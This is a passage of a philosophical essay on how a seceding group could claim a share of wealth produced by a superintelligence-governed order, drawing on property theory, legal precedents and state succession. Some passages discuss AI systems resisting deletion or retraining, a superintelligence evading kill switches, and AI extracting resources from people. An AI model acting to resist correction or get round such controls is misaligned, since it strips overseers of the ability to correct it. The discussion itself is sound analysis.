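That is a good argument against nationalisation by a single country, but 0.90 is still extremely unequal. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, though charities and governments could buy shares for them. The million's claim would then depend on their grandparents' savings when the shares went on sale. If most of the district's people were subsistence farmers at the time, their grandchildren might own almost none of the world's output, however many factories now stand on their land, whereas the grandchildren of prosperous professionals might own a good deal of it.

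Critics also object that the plan would enormously reward founders and early investors, and that some of these people made a catastrophe more likely by joining the race to build such systems. A defender can reply that they followed the rules of their time, and that a government can tax very large fortunes without confiscating them. This reply is weaker here than for ordinary fortunes, because investors would have taken the risk for much less than the prospect of their heirs owning most of a world a thousand times richer.

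Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects that people may have to rethink governance after that, so using it to settle a dispute a century later would be a stretch.

### The superintelligence's own claim

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who damage them. Their case doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious or deserves anything. Companies own their AI systems today and may delete or retrain any system whose goals differ from theirs. A capable system with different goals therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to strike first.

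In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had. Enforceable contracts let them trade repeatedly instead. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, after 1,667 exchanges it has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Property rights belong with contract rights because a contract is worth little to a party that can't keep what it earns. The law already gives all of these rights to corporations, which aren't human either.

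Under this argument, an AI is owed only part of what it makes. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI invents a vaccine for people in return for computing power. If a superintelligence had worked under contracts like this, it would own its earnings, and its customers would own most of the 1,000 units.

The argument also assumes that people still have something to offer. A superintelligence that runs the courts doesn't need anyone to grant it property rights, so the million can't offer those rights in exchange for peace. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their workings private, because those rights would make people less safe. A superintelligence that governs the world has probably already done all three.

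Anyone who thinks the superintelligence is a person has a more direct argument. Locke says every man owns his own person and the work of his hands. If the superintelligence has a life of its own, and nobody asked whether it wanted to work, its shareholders have been living on forced labour. So have the million, who would then have a weak claim to a share of the proceeds when they leave.

If the superintelligence did own everything, the million would have to live on gifts or trade. Salib and Goldstein explain why trade might continue even with an AI that is better than people at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But people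 do need energy, so an AI that was short of energy would do better without them.

A superintelligence is most likely to be short of power stations and data centres, so the departing million might find the negotiations easier if they asked for farmland, medicines and designs instead.

### Inherited knowledge

AI companies' systems learned from books, programs, photographs and measurements that an enormous number of people had made, many of them long dead. Locke's own account of bread is a good argument for counting these people. He credits the ploughman and the baker, but also whoever broke in the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough and the mill. By the same reasoning, the people who wrote the world's textbooks may share the credit for a superintelligence. Nobody could work out what each of them contributed, so perhaps humanity should hold the claim jointly.

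Locke didn't conclude that the ox-breaker owned part of the loaf. Presumably the farmer had bought the oxen. An AI company might similarly say that readers had already paid the authors, or that the authors had given their work away. It could also say that it took nothing, because a book is still there after a machine has read it. That is only partly true, because a translator can lose her customers to a system that her published work helped to train.

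A harder objection is that everybody uses inherited knowledge. A surgeon depends on centuries of anatomy, and hardly anyone thinks humanity owns her house. One answer is that she does owe something and pays it in taxes. That seems reasonable, but it supports taxing the superintelligence's output rather than joint ownership of every factory.

The claim might also weaken with time. After a century, most of what the superintelligence knows could come from its own experiments. Defenders of joint ownership would then have to say that early contributions still count however much work comes after them, as Locke counts the labour of those who dug the iron for the plough.

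This claim appeals to the million because it comes from what their ancestors wrote and discovered, so it shouldn't lapse when they leave the order. But it would give them a share in everything the superintelligence made, and no better claim to the machines in their own district than to machines on the other side of the world.

Joint ownership would also be hard to manage. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, discuss proposals to hold the resources of space in common or divide them equally among everyone. They warn that people have little incentive to make good use of what everyone owns, and that if many people own small pieces, any of them can hold up a project. The same problems could arise with the order's factories. If each of ten billion owners had a veto, closing a factory would require all of them to agree.

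Goldstein and Salib would rather leave resources in private hands and use taxes to move money from the rich to the poor, who gain more from each extra dollar. They add that the first owners won't necessarily keep their advantage, since Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads and neither dominates world markets today. That history may be a poor guide here, because Rockefeller's rivals were about as intelligent as he was. Taxation is also less useful to the million who leave, since they would no longer have a vote on how much tax the order's companies pay.

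### If nobody deserves it

Some philosophers think that even a talented person's own work doesn't settle who should get the product. According to Cohen (1995), in *Marx and Locke on land and labour*, John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin hold that talented people are merely lucky, so principles of equality should govern what people's talents produce as well as what nature produces. Robert Nozick rejects equality as a principle for either.

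G. A. Cohen is most interested in a position between these two. Lucero-Montaño explains in *G. A. Cohen* that it lets people own themselves and their powers but has everyone share natural resources equally. This compromise was meant to protect people from having to hand over what their own abilities produce. A superintelligence isn't one of anybody's abilities. Unless it is a person, it looks more like a river or a seam of copper than like a surgeon's skill, so even someone who firmly believes that people own themselves could favour sharing its output equally.

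Unlike a river, the superintelligence had engineers, and the compromise should let them keep what their talents produced. But it is hard to believe that a few years of engineering produced everything the superintelligence did over the following hundred years, including its redesigns of itself. A generous payment to the engineers would leave nearly all of the output to share.

Sharing by need would give the million less than equal sharing if their needs were modest, and might give them nothing once they could support themselves. It also raises the question of whether the order must meet needs that people create by leaving. Someone who gives up a job to paint may need money, but the former employer doesn't usually have to supply it. Equal sharing avoids that question. If nobody earned the output, the million had their share without earning it, and it isn't clear why leaving the order's government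 should make them lose it.

Some egalitarians would disagree. Rawls applied his principles of distribution within a society and rejected a global version. A follower of Rawls could say that the million were owed a fair share as members of the order but are owed much less once they have their own state. On that view, the order would have a financial reason to let them go.

### A right to income or a right to control

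A person can have a claim to part of what a machine makes without having a claim to the machine. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts proposals for sharing the wealth from advanced AI by how much control they give people over capital, which here mostly means the machines and the companies that own them. The paper doesn't discuss secession, so the last column of this table is an inference.

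| Arrangement | What people have | What the million might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of machines | Whatever the owners still choose to give |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Nothing, unless a treaty continues the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital that the state owns for them | A part of the fund, if the two sides divide it |
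| Universal basic capital | Their own shares or other assets | Their shares, wherever they live |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines that they can shut down | The machines and the switches |

Philanthropy could be very generous. Bostrom calculates that a person who owned 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. But the million people leaving would depend on whether the owner, and later the heirs, wanted to give.

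Trammell and Ho describe a similar worry about basic income. Democracy and the welfare state may have grown after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed workers, who could strike. People whose labour is worth nothing can't threaten to withhold it, so they might want control of some capital instead. But Trammell and Ho also point out that developed countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value much, especially the elderly. This is less reassuring for people who leave the order than for those who stay, because governments usually treat their own pensioners much better than foreigners.

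Shares are safer in this respect, since shareholders can collect dividends wherever they or the company move, but shares may not give them much control. Bostrom suggests that a company could issue some shares with one vote and others with 1,000, so the million might receive their full part of the profits and have almost no say in how the company makes them. A superintelligence that writes company law could also change the rules.

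Kill switches would let owners stop their machines during a dispute, much as workers stop work in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would be very dangerous. Bostrom mentions a milder version that would require several parties to act together to disable important AI hardware. Neither version would give the million much power over an order that gets only 1% of its output from their district, and a superintelligence might well find a way round the switches.

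People might also be free to take cash and buy whatever control they want. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of cash. People may save too little, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone's political freedom, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of individuals. The million could deal with the saving and investment problems themselves by pooling their payments in a fund, but only if the order was willing to sell them something worth owning.

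The arguments from inherited knowledge and from equality can therefore support a claim to an income without supporting a claim to control any particular factory. To claim control as well, the million would need something like Miller's argument from security.

### Barrel hoops from another man's trees

The land under the factories matters more if the order built some of them on ground that the million's families owned, using the families' copper and timber. The old legal doctrine of accession deals with a smaller version of this problem. It decides who owns a thing when one person's work has transformed another person's material.

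In *Wetherbee v. Green* (Michigan Supreme Court, 1871), landowners sued to get 158,000 barrel hoops that George Wetherbee had made from trees on their land. Wetherbee said he had bought the timber from a man listed in the land records as a part-owner, without knowing that the man had already sold his interest. The standing trees were worth $25, according to Wetherbee, and the hoops were worth nearly $700.

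Cooley, who wrote the court's opinion, held that if Wetherbee could prove he had acted in good faith, he would own the hoops and the landowners would get compensation for their trees. Giving them the hoops would have paid them 28 times what they had lost and punished Wetherbee for an honest mistake. The trial judge had refused to hear Wetherbee's evidence, so Cooley ordered a new trial.

Some earlier courts had asked whether anyone could still recognise the original material in the finished thing. Cooley thought this was a poor test, because someone might trace a piece of wood into a church organ, but nobody thinks the owner of the wood should therefore get the organ. He cared much more that the labour had "swallowed up" the value of the wood.

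The precedent strongly favors the order, because its machinery is worth far more than almost any field. But Wetherbee claimed only the hoops, not the woodland. By analogy, the order could keep what it had made from the families' copper and pay them what the copper was worth in the ground, while the families kept their land.

The order would also need to have acted in good faith. In a New York case that Cooley discusses, a man had knowingly turned someone else's corn into whisky, and the court gave the whisky to the owner of the corn. Wetherbee had at least paid for a search of the land records. A superintelligence could read every deed, so it would struggle to show that it had made an honest mistake about who owned a field. It might more plausibly have been mistaken about whether the order had the right to take the field, since philosophers still disagree about that. But in a later opinion,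 Cooley describes the doctrine as covering mistakes of fact, which wouldn't obviously include a mistake in political philosophy.

If the superintelligence knew that the land wasn't the order's to use, the million could cite the whisky case to claim the factories themselves. Losing the factories would be a penalty of perhaps a hundred thousand times what the land used to produce, and part of it would fall on people in the remaining order who didn't know where their electricity came from. Even so, letting the superintelligence keep whatever it improved enough would be worse, because it could then acquire almost anything by taking and improving it.

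### When the group never asked

The order might accept that the land belongs to the million and send them a bill for improving it. Cooley dealt with this kind of demand in *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin*, six years after *Wetherbee*. John and Michael Hertin, business partners, had mistaken a boundary and cut firewood on a mining company's land. They stacked it beside a lake, and the company took it and disposed of it. The partners asked the company to pay for their work, which accounted for about two thirds of the wood's value.

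Cooley held that the company did not have to pay, although he thought it highly probable that paying would have caused it no hardship. The company might have preferred its trees standing. He compared the case to that of a workman who thoroughly alters the wrong house while the owner is away. If the workman could charge for this, the owner would have to pay for alterations he never wanted or give up the house. Anyone who owned property could face such bills if people could charge for improvements that nobody had requested.

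This strongly supports the million if they never asked for the drained fields and new roads. They could keep both when they leave, and the order couldn't subtract the cost from whatever else it owed them. Much the same seems true of what the order did for them as children. Nobody can ask for vaccinations or schooling as a baby, so it would be strange to bill them for these as adults.

Cooley mentions some evidence that the company's officials knew about the cutting, in which case they might have had a duty to warn the Hertins about their mistake. A family that watched a factory go up, enjoyed free power from it for sixty years and never complained is in a similar position to the company. But silence is weak evidence of agreement if the family thought complaining to a superintelligence was pointless. If the district's people voted for the factories, they did ask for them, and the terms they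 voted for should decide who pays.

The ruling helps the million avoid paying, but it doesn't clearly help them keep a factory that the order wants to take away. According to Cooley, the aim of accession is to save both parties from loss as far as possible. The Hertins couldn't put the trees back. A superintelligence probably could remove its factory and restore the field, which would leave each side with what belongs to it. The million would also have trouble arguing both that they never wanted the factory and that they are entitled to it.

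### How much the land contributed

Cooley thought that a court should always ask how much each side's property or labour had contributed to the finished thing. Locke's answer for farmland was that labour contributes nearly everything. According to Lucero-Montaño, Cohen finds the following calculation behind it:

share due to labour = (yield with labour − yield without labour) ÷ yield with labour

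Cohen tests this on a piece of land where water trickles out at ten gallons a year. Someone spends an hour digging a well, which gives a thousand gallons a year. By the calculation, digging produced 99% of the water and the land produced 1%. Digging did make the land yield a hundred times as much, but all the water came out of the land, so it doesn't follow that digging produced 99% of it.

The calculation can also contradict itself. If a field yields no crop without labour, labour gets credit for the whole crop. But the same labour on infertile ground would yield nothing, so the fertile land gets credit for the whole crop too.

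The order runs into this problem if it says that the superintelligence made nearly everything. Without the superintelligence, the world would make about 1 unit instead of 1,000, which gives the superintelligence 99.9% of the credit. Without people taking part, the world would make 900, which gives people 10%. Each figure correctly describes how much output would be lost, but they add up to 109.9%, so they can't both be shares of the output to be divided.

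Daniel Russell defends Locke in *Locke on Land and Labor*, arguing that "direction is the essence of labor". Labour aims at making something people can use, so working "in just any old way" doesn't count. This may deal with the case of the man who ploughs infertile ground, and it gives a reason to credit the digger rather than the land, since land has no aims. In the district, the credit would go to whoever decides what the machines are for. That might be an elected assembly, if the superintelligence follows the assembly's instructions. If the superintelligence chooses its own aims, the people of the order have no better claim to its work than the million do.

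Cohen's objection applies less to Cooley's method than to Locke's. Locke compared the yields of cultivated and wild land, as Lucero-Montaño notes, while Cooley compared prices. The $25 was roughly what Wetherbee would have had to pay for similar trees, so it measured the landowners' loss without anyone having to decide how much of a hoop's value came from the wood. For a factory site, the equivalent would be the amount saved by building there instead of at the next best site, which also limits what a family could get by holding out. That amount could be substantial if the site had a cold river and cold rivers were scarce.

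Cohen has another objection, which would apply even if labour created all the value. People don't all get the same chance to work on good land, because others may have taken it first, so producing a great deal from the best land doesn't show that someone should keep everything he produced. The million could say the same about chips and power stations. If AI companies, and later the order, had taken nearly all of them before most of the million were born, the tiny amount that the million have produced is poor evidence of what they would have produced with a fair chance.

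## Rules for calculating the group's share

The superintelligence and humanity can't each claim everything the world would lose without them, because the two claims add up to more than the world makes. The million therefore need another rule for calculating their share, which could be anything from a ten-thousandth of a unit to 10 units a year, depending on the rule they choose.

### Five answers from the same figures

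The order produces 1,000 units a year. The superintelligence could make 900 alone, while people could make 1 without it. The calculations assume that the group's million members, who are one ten-thousandth of humanity, add as much to output as any other million people. Their marginal contribution is total output with them minus total output without them. The Shapley value averages marginal contributions over every sequence in which the contributors could have joined.

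| Rule | Calculation | Units a year | Compared with the 0.02 units the million use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old output | 1 ÷ 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| Shapley value | (1 + 100) ÷ 2 ÷ 10,000 | 0.00505 | 25% |
| Marginal contribution | 1,000 − 999.99 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Equal share | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 | 0.1 | 5 times |
| Location | Output of the machines in the district | 10 | 500 times |

The largest answer is 100,000 times the smallest. Growth accounts for a factor of 1,000, because output has risen a thousandfold and an equal share has risen with it. Geography accounts for the other factor of 100, because the machines in the district make 100 times the world average for a million people. The million people and the order therefore disagree separately about whether people should benefit from growth that a superintelligence caused and about whether it matters where the superintelligence put its machines.

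The marginal contribution and the Shapley value fall in between because they credit people only with growth that depends on them. A million people add 0.01 units working alongside the superintelligence, compared with the 0.0001 they made without it.

Only an equal share or the location rule would let the million people keep living as they do. With 0.01 units, they would have to halve their consumption, though they would still have a hundred times what a million people used to live on.

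Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives some support to the old-output rule. Nozick reads Locke's requirement to leave "enough, and as good" to mean that taking a resource must not make others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. An order that left the million no poorer than their great-grandparents might claim to meet that standard, but people might have grown richer than their great-grandparents even without the superintelligence. If the world had kept growing at 2% a year for a century, it would now make about 7.2 units, and the million's share would be 0.00072. The old-output figure is therefore probably too low even as a minimum.

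### Equal shares of output and of compute

If nobody deserves the output more than anyone else, a natural rule is to divide it by headcount. In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a similar way to divide computing power, which he called universal basic compute. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use it, sell it or give it away.

Altman was thinking of people who trade in the same economy. A million people leaving the order would have to decide whether to take their ten-thousandth of its compute as a yearly service or as hardware. The service would grow as the order built more data centres, but the hardware wouldn't. If the order's compute doubled every two years, it would have 32 times as much after a decade, and the group's hardware would amount to one part in 320,000 of that, even if every chip still worked.

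Production also needs more than compute. A group with its full share of chips but no power stations would make very little. To make 0.1 units a year, the million would need a balanced set of machines, equivalent to about 1% of those now in their district. The order could leave them that 1% and remove the rest.

Dividing by headcount has a precedent. Aust, in *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives*, a 2009 note for the United Nations, says that the two states that succeeded Czechoslovakia favoured a settlement of roughly two to one, in line with their populations. Headcount is also practical because both sides can check it. The million can count themselves, but they would struggle to find a mistake in the thousand pages of calculations a superintelligence could produce about who contributed what.

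The million would receive 0.1 units whether they had worked hard or done nothing, but the people who stay would also receive their share regardless of work. A stronger objection to an equal division is that some of the million may already own part of the output. If they keep their shares in the order's companies and also collect an equal share of everything those companies make, they receive part of that output twice. An equal division would have to subtract what they already hold.

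### Scotland's share of the North Sea

Scottish politics offers an example of the choice between dividing resources by headcount and by location. The United Kingdom raised £3,928 million from North Sea oil and gas in 2025–26. The Scottish Government's *Government expenditure & revenue Scotland 2025-26* calculates Scotland's share as £313 million (8.0%) by population or £3,153 million (80.3%) by geography. The Scottish Government explains that both figures rest on an assumption about how much revenue to assign to Scotland, because the official regional accounts treat the seabed as a separate region.

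The tenfold difference changes how Scotland's finances look. With the geographical share, public revenue per person in Scotland was £17,718, almost the same as the UK average of £17,720. With North Sea revenue excluded from both figures, Scotland's revenue per person was £514 below the average.

Social Europe's *Scotland And Oil* argues against the geographical share. It says that people in Scotland and the rest of Britain had agreed to own resources like oil in common behind a "veil of geological ignorance", before anyone knew where the oil was, so the Scots can't withdraw from that agreement just because they turned out to be lucky. The million may be in the same position if their district joined the order before anyone knew where the superintelligence would build.

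An agreement to share luck is a kind of insurance, which would be worth very little if members could take back their premiums once they knew their own houses hadn't burned down. This weakens one answer the departing group could give, that it agreed to share only while everyone lived under one government.

A location rule also gives rich districts a reason to leave. *Regional Resources and Democratic Secessionism* (2018) finds that oil wealth raised support for secession in Scotland. It compares Scotland with Wales, which also has a separatist party but would gain nothing from oil off the Scottish coast. Dietrich's proposal to share revenue from jointly developed deposits would weaken this incentive, but he adds that a new state that stops extracting the oil owes nothing for the lost revenue, since any state may change its energy policy. By analogy, the million could switch off the factories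 in their district without compensating the order for the lost 10 units a year, though the order could then reasonably ask for its machines back.

The origin of a machine's output is also harder to locate than an oilfield. The factories in the district may follow designs and instructions that the superintelligence sends from data centres on other continents. If those account for nine tenths of the value of what the factories make, a statistician might attribute only 1 of every 10 units of output to the district.

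### What the law of state property divides

The *1983 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* sets out rules for dividing a state's property when part of its territory breaks away. The new state gets all the old state's immovable property in the territory, such as buildings. It also gets movable property connected with the old state's activity there, and an "equitable proportion" of the other movable property. The two states may agree on a different division, and either may still raise the question of fair compensation.

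This rule would favour the million people leaving. They would get the reactors and factories in the district, the robots that work in its clinics, and a fraction of the order's movable equipment elsewhere. They would also get the records they need to run the district, and could ask for copies of other records at their own expense. Copying would suit the order because its most useful possessions may be designs.

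But the convention covers only what the old state owns under its own law. If the superintelligence writes the law, it could transfer every factory to a company the day before the million leave. A similar problem arose in Yugoslavia, under whose constitution property belonged to society as a whole, not to the state. According to Aust, that created more room for delay.

The convention is more generous to former colonies and other dependent territories, which also receive part of the property they helped to create elsewhere, in proportion to their contribution. If the order had ruled the district as a colony, the million might use this rule to claim a share of the data centres on other continents. The share would be small, because they contribute 0.01 of the order's 1,000 units, or one part in 100,000, which is a tenth of their share by headcount. It would be larger if the calculation went back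 to the years when human workers still built most of the data centres.

Governments have shown little interest in these rules. The convention needs fifteen states to enter into force, and only seven had accepted it by August 2009. Aust thinks it relied too heavily on equity and gave states no clear guidance on how to divide anything. *The Agreement on Succession Issues and Some Dilemmas Regarding Its Implementation* (Škrk, Polak Petrič and Rakovec, 2015) says, however, that the convention's rules reflect customary law and that mediators drew on them in the Yugoslav negotiations. Aust thinks the parties to those negotiations reached agreement mostly through "old-fashioned horse-trading".

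The five states that succeeded Yugoslavia took almost ten years to reach the *Agreement on Succession Issues* (2001). It divided physical property inside the old country mostly by location. Each state kept the buildings on its territory and the movable property that was there when it declared independence, except for military equipment and objects important to another state's cultural heritage. Nobody valued what each state received or paid compensation for it.

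They used percentages for what lay outside the country, and the percentages depended on the asset.

| State | Assets at the Bank for International Settlements | Embassies and consulates, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 13.20% | 15% |
| Croatia | 28.49% | 23.5% |
| Macedonia | 5.40% | 8% |
| Slovenia | 16.39% | 14% |
| Federal Republic of Yugoslavia | 36.52% | 39.5% |

The percentages for the bank assets match the "IMF key", which the International Monetary Fund used to divide Yugoslavia's position in the fund. Vreme's *Splitting The Property* (1995) calls it the only method left after Serbian and Croatian experts blocked all the others. The key did not divide assets by population, since Slovenia's share was larger than its roughly 8% of Yugoslavia's people. The agreement explicitly gives Bosnia and Macedonia more of the embassies than they would have received under the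 key.

These figures suggest that "equitable proportion" is a range negotiators can narrow, since even the largest relative change between the two columns, Macedonia's, is an increase of about half. But the opening positions of the million and the order would differ by a factor of 100,000, and good will alone is unlikely to close that gap. They would have to agree on a principle before bargaining over the details.

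If one of the Yugoslav states took movable property without permission from the territory of the state entitled to it, the state that took it had to return it or pay full compensation. The million could ask for the same rule, but applied from an earlier date, such as the day they announced their vote, so that the order couldn't remove the district's movable property before they left.

The rules should include a careful provision for disputes. Most remedies need the consent of the states concerned, so one unwilling government can block them. A superintelligence could hold out in the same way, for at least as long as the governments that succeeded Yugoslavia did. Škrk and colleagues report that people with foreign-currency savings in Yugoslav banks went unpaid for more than two decades because those governments couldn't agree on how to divide the old federation's guarantees of the savings.

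### Communities that people can leave

One of Nozick's arguments supports giving people a share equal to what they add. He imagines that anyone can create a world and fill it with whatever people they like, but that everyone in it can also leave and create their own. If someone creates a world to rule as its absolute monarch, the subjects soon leave. A community lasts only if no group of its members would rather form a community without the others.

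If a community of a hundred people gives one member more than she adds, the other ninety-nine will move to a copy of the community without her, where they would be better off. So in a lasting community, nobody gets more than their marginal contribution. A member also won't get much less than that if other communities want her, because one of them will make her a better offer.

The remaining order would lose 0.01 units if the million left, so on this argument it would offer them at most that much to stay. But if the superintelligence governs the whole world, no other community is bidding for them, so they would accept as little as the 0.0001 units they could make alone. Nozick's argument therefore leaves a hundredfold range of possible offers, and the order has no reason to make the highest one.

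The argument is also about what people would receive as members. Once the million have left, they contribute nothing, and a strict follower of Nozick could say that the order owes them nothing after that. To claim a share, the million would need to show that they received too little while they were members, or that the order still uses something they made.

The figure of 0.01 assumes that every million people add the same amount, but people may be easier or harder to replace than that. If a hundred million people could supply everything the superintelligence needs from humans, it would lose nothing when a million of the others left, and their marginal contribution would be zero. Suppose instead that each of 10,000 groups of a million supplied a different part of something indispensable, so that the order would lose all 100 units that depend on people if any one group left. Each group could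 then claim 100 units, and their claims would total a million units when only 1,000 exist.

### Averaging over who joined first

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this problem in 1953. If humanity and the superintelligence are the two contributors, there are two orders in which they could have joined:

- If humanity comes first, it makes 1 unit, and the superintelligence then adds 999.
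- If the superintelligence comes first, it makes 900 units, and humanity then adds 100.

Humanity's Shapley value is the average of 1 and 100, or 50.5 units. The superintelligence's is the average of 999 and 900, or 949.5. The two values add up to 1,000, so nothing gets counted twice. If people split humanity's part equally, the million receive 0.00505 units, which is halfway between the two ends of Nozick's range.

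Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions: it divides the whole output, gives equal shares to contributors who add the same amounts, gives nothing to anyone who never adds anything, and lets shares be added together when the same contributors run two separate enterprises. These are attractive conditions for dividing the profits of a partnership. Averaging over the possible orders of arrival is harder to defend as history, because humanity came first. Someone who cared only about the actual order would credit humanity with 1 unit and the million with 0.0001.

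The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose again that the superintelligence needs only the first hundred million people. If humanity counts as one contributor, its value stays at 50.5 units. If each of the ten billion people counts separately, their combined value falls to about 1 unit, because most of them would usually join too late to add anything to the superintelligence's output. The million's share then drops from 0.00505 units to 0.0001. Workers form unions for roughly this reason, which suggests that the million would do better if all ten billion people settled humanity's share with the superintelligence before anyone left.

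If the superintelligence is a tool that everybody owns, it isn't a contributor, so humanity made all 1,000 units and the million people's equal share is 0.1 units. The dispute over who made the wealth therefore has to be settled before anyone can calculate the group's share.

The group's share also depends on who owned the land and materials. The superintelligence can make 900 units alone only if it may use the world's rivers, ore and building sites without asking. If people own those and could lawfully refuse, it could make nothing alone, and humanity's value would be the average of 1 and 1,000, or 500.5 units. The million would get about 0.05, ten times as much as before and more than twice what they use. Using the figure of 900 therefore already involves a judgment about property. That makes the Shapley value a poor way to settle a dispute about property, though it may work well once the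 two sides have agreed on who owned what to begin with.

### Which year's value

The million might instead be asking for compensation because the order took their district by force a century ago. They would then have to decide which year's value to use.

The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in a treaty of 1868. Soldiers confirmed in 1874 that the hills contained gold. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for them, and the Sioux refused to sell for less than $70 million. Congress took the hills in 1877. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980) that the government owed just compensation, including interest. The starting point was the hills' market value in 1877, $17.1 million.

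In *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979), the Court of Claims set simple interest at 5% a year on the original sum, so no interest accrued on earlier interest. By 1980 the interest came to about $88 million of an award of more than $105 million, as the government's lawyer told the US Supreme Court. If the court had compounded the interest every year, the award would have been about $2.6 billion.

The same choices would have even larger effects on the million. Suppose that the district was worth twenty years of its old output when the order took it, or 0.002 units. A hundred years later, the order might owe any of these sums:

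| Method | One-off payment in units |
|---|---|
| Value when the order took the district | 0.002 |
| The same with 5% simple interest | 0.012 |
| The same with 5% compound interest | 0.26 |
| The old value, raised in line with world output | 2 |
| Twenty years of what the district's machines make now | 200 |

The payment of 200 units is too high for land, because it includes the value of machines that the million didn't build. The payment of 0.002 is too low, since the order has had the use of the district for a century. Simple interest also seems hard to justify, because an owner paid on time could have reinvested the interest. That leaves a sum between 0.26 and 2 units. The higher figure seems fairer if the families would have kept their land and shared in the general rise in prices, and the lower one if they would probably have sold it early.

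Money may also be the wrong remedy. Plains Humanities' *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* reports that the amount due had passed $600 million by the late 1990s and that the Sioux still refused it. A group that wants to govern itself in a particular valley could reasonably refuse money too.

If the order took nothing by force, the two sides are dividing common property, and the day of departure is a more natural date for valuing it. Negotiators don't always use that date. The Yugoslav states agreed in 2001 to divide their embassies according to what the buildings had been worth at the end of 1990. An old valuation does little harm when prices move slowly, but an economy that has grown a thousandfold in a century doubles about every ten years. Revenue from resources can also fall quickly. Scotland's geographical share of North Sea revenue fell from £4,370 million in 2023–24 to £3,153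 million two years later, according to the Scottish Government. A percentage would protect the group against such changes better than a fixed sum.

### Leaving with nothing

The order might reply that people who leave a common enterprise take nothing with them. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted a similar argument in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). Hutterites are Christians who farm together and hold their property in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church, and they asked for a share of the colony's assets. The court refused because the colony's articles of association gave departing and expelled members no claim to its property.

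They hadn't owned part of the farm while they lived there either. In a later tax case that applied the decision, a Canadian judge, Thurlow, found that a colony's members had no right to its profits, individually or collectively, and were entitled only to subsistence. If the order had always promised people a comfortable life and never a share of its output, it could argue that the million are giving up the only thing it owed them.

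The rule makes sense for a colony. If each person who left took an equal part of the farm, a few departures might force the others to sell it. That reason doesn't apply to the order, because an equal share for the million would take 0.01% of its output. The Hutterites had also agreed to the articles, while the million may have been born into the order and never signed anything. Justice Pigeon, who dissented, was troubled that people who must give up everything they have worked for have little real freedom to change religion. The expelled members could at least look for jobs and homes elsewhere in Canada, whereas people who left the order with nothing would have nowhere to go if it governed the whole Earth.

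A rule against sharing with people who leave would also give an order a reason to expel its critics before they could ask for a division. In *The Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v Hofer*, another colony asked a court to make four expelled men leave its land. The men said their expulsion was unfair, and in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada sided with them because the colony hadn't given proper notice. Even where the rule applies, members should get a fair hearing before they lose their home.

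### What the ability to leave is worth

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) examines how much a superintelligence would leave to people if it cared nothing for their welfare. In the paper's model, people produce zinc, and the superintelligence is strong enough to take it all. But people can flee to the territory of a rival superintelligence that takes less, and bring part of their capacity to produce zinc. The local superintelligence may therefore prefer to take a moderate amount every year.

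Suppose that it could take 10 units of zinc this year and only 2 a year after people fled, or else 6 every year if they stayed. Let *d* be the value it puts today on a unit that it will receive next year. It takes the moderate amount if:

*d* × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

With these numbers, *d* must be at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass such a test easily, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

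The condition has the same form when people have nowhere to flee. A superintelligence that takes everything still gets less the following year, because people have little reason to produce what they can't keep. So a patient superintelligence holds back whether or not people can leave. The ability to leave matters most if the superintelligence is impatient and takes everything at once. People who can flee then lose less in later years, while trapped people go on losing everything they produce. Thompson also expects rival superintelligences to compete for people by taking less from them.

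The million, however, want to govern themselves rather than join a rival, and no other superintelligence will protect them or bid for their work. They also have little to withhold, because the order loses only 0.01 units when they stop working for it. If all ten billion people stopped, it would lose 100 units, a tenth of everything it makes.

An independent district might do more for the people who stay than for the million who leave, by giving those who stay somewhere to go. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per km², it would hold only 39 million people, or 0.4% of humanity. But a few such districts might make the order a little more careful about how it treated everyone else. They would also give the order a reason to make the first departure look unattractive, perhaps by offering the million as little as possible.

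Thompson's model predicts how a superintelligence would behave but doesn't address what it owes anyone. Some philosophers connect the two. David Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that fair terms are those that rational bargainers would accept, but he doesn't let people bargain with what they gained by making others worse off. John Rawls went further and denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a principle of justice.

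Rawls's view is more convincing. If bargaining power created entitlements, the million's fair share would fall each time the superintelligence found a way to do without people, and it could deliberately shrink their share by building more robots. Gauthier's restriction helps only if the two sides already agree on what the superintelligence was entitled to build with. Bargaining power still matters for the design of a settlement, though not for what the million deserve. South Sudan's oil stopped flowing when neither side could make the other keep to fair terms, which is a reason to give the million spare parts and their own power stations.

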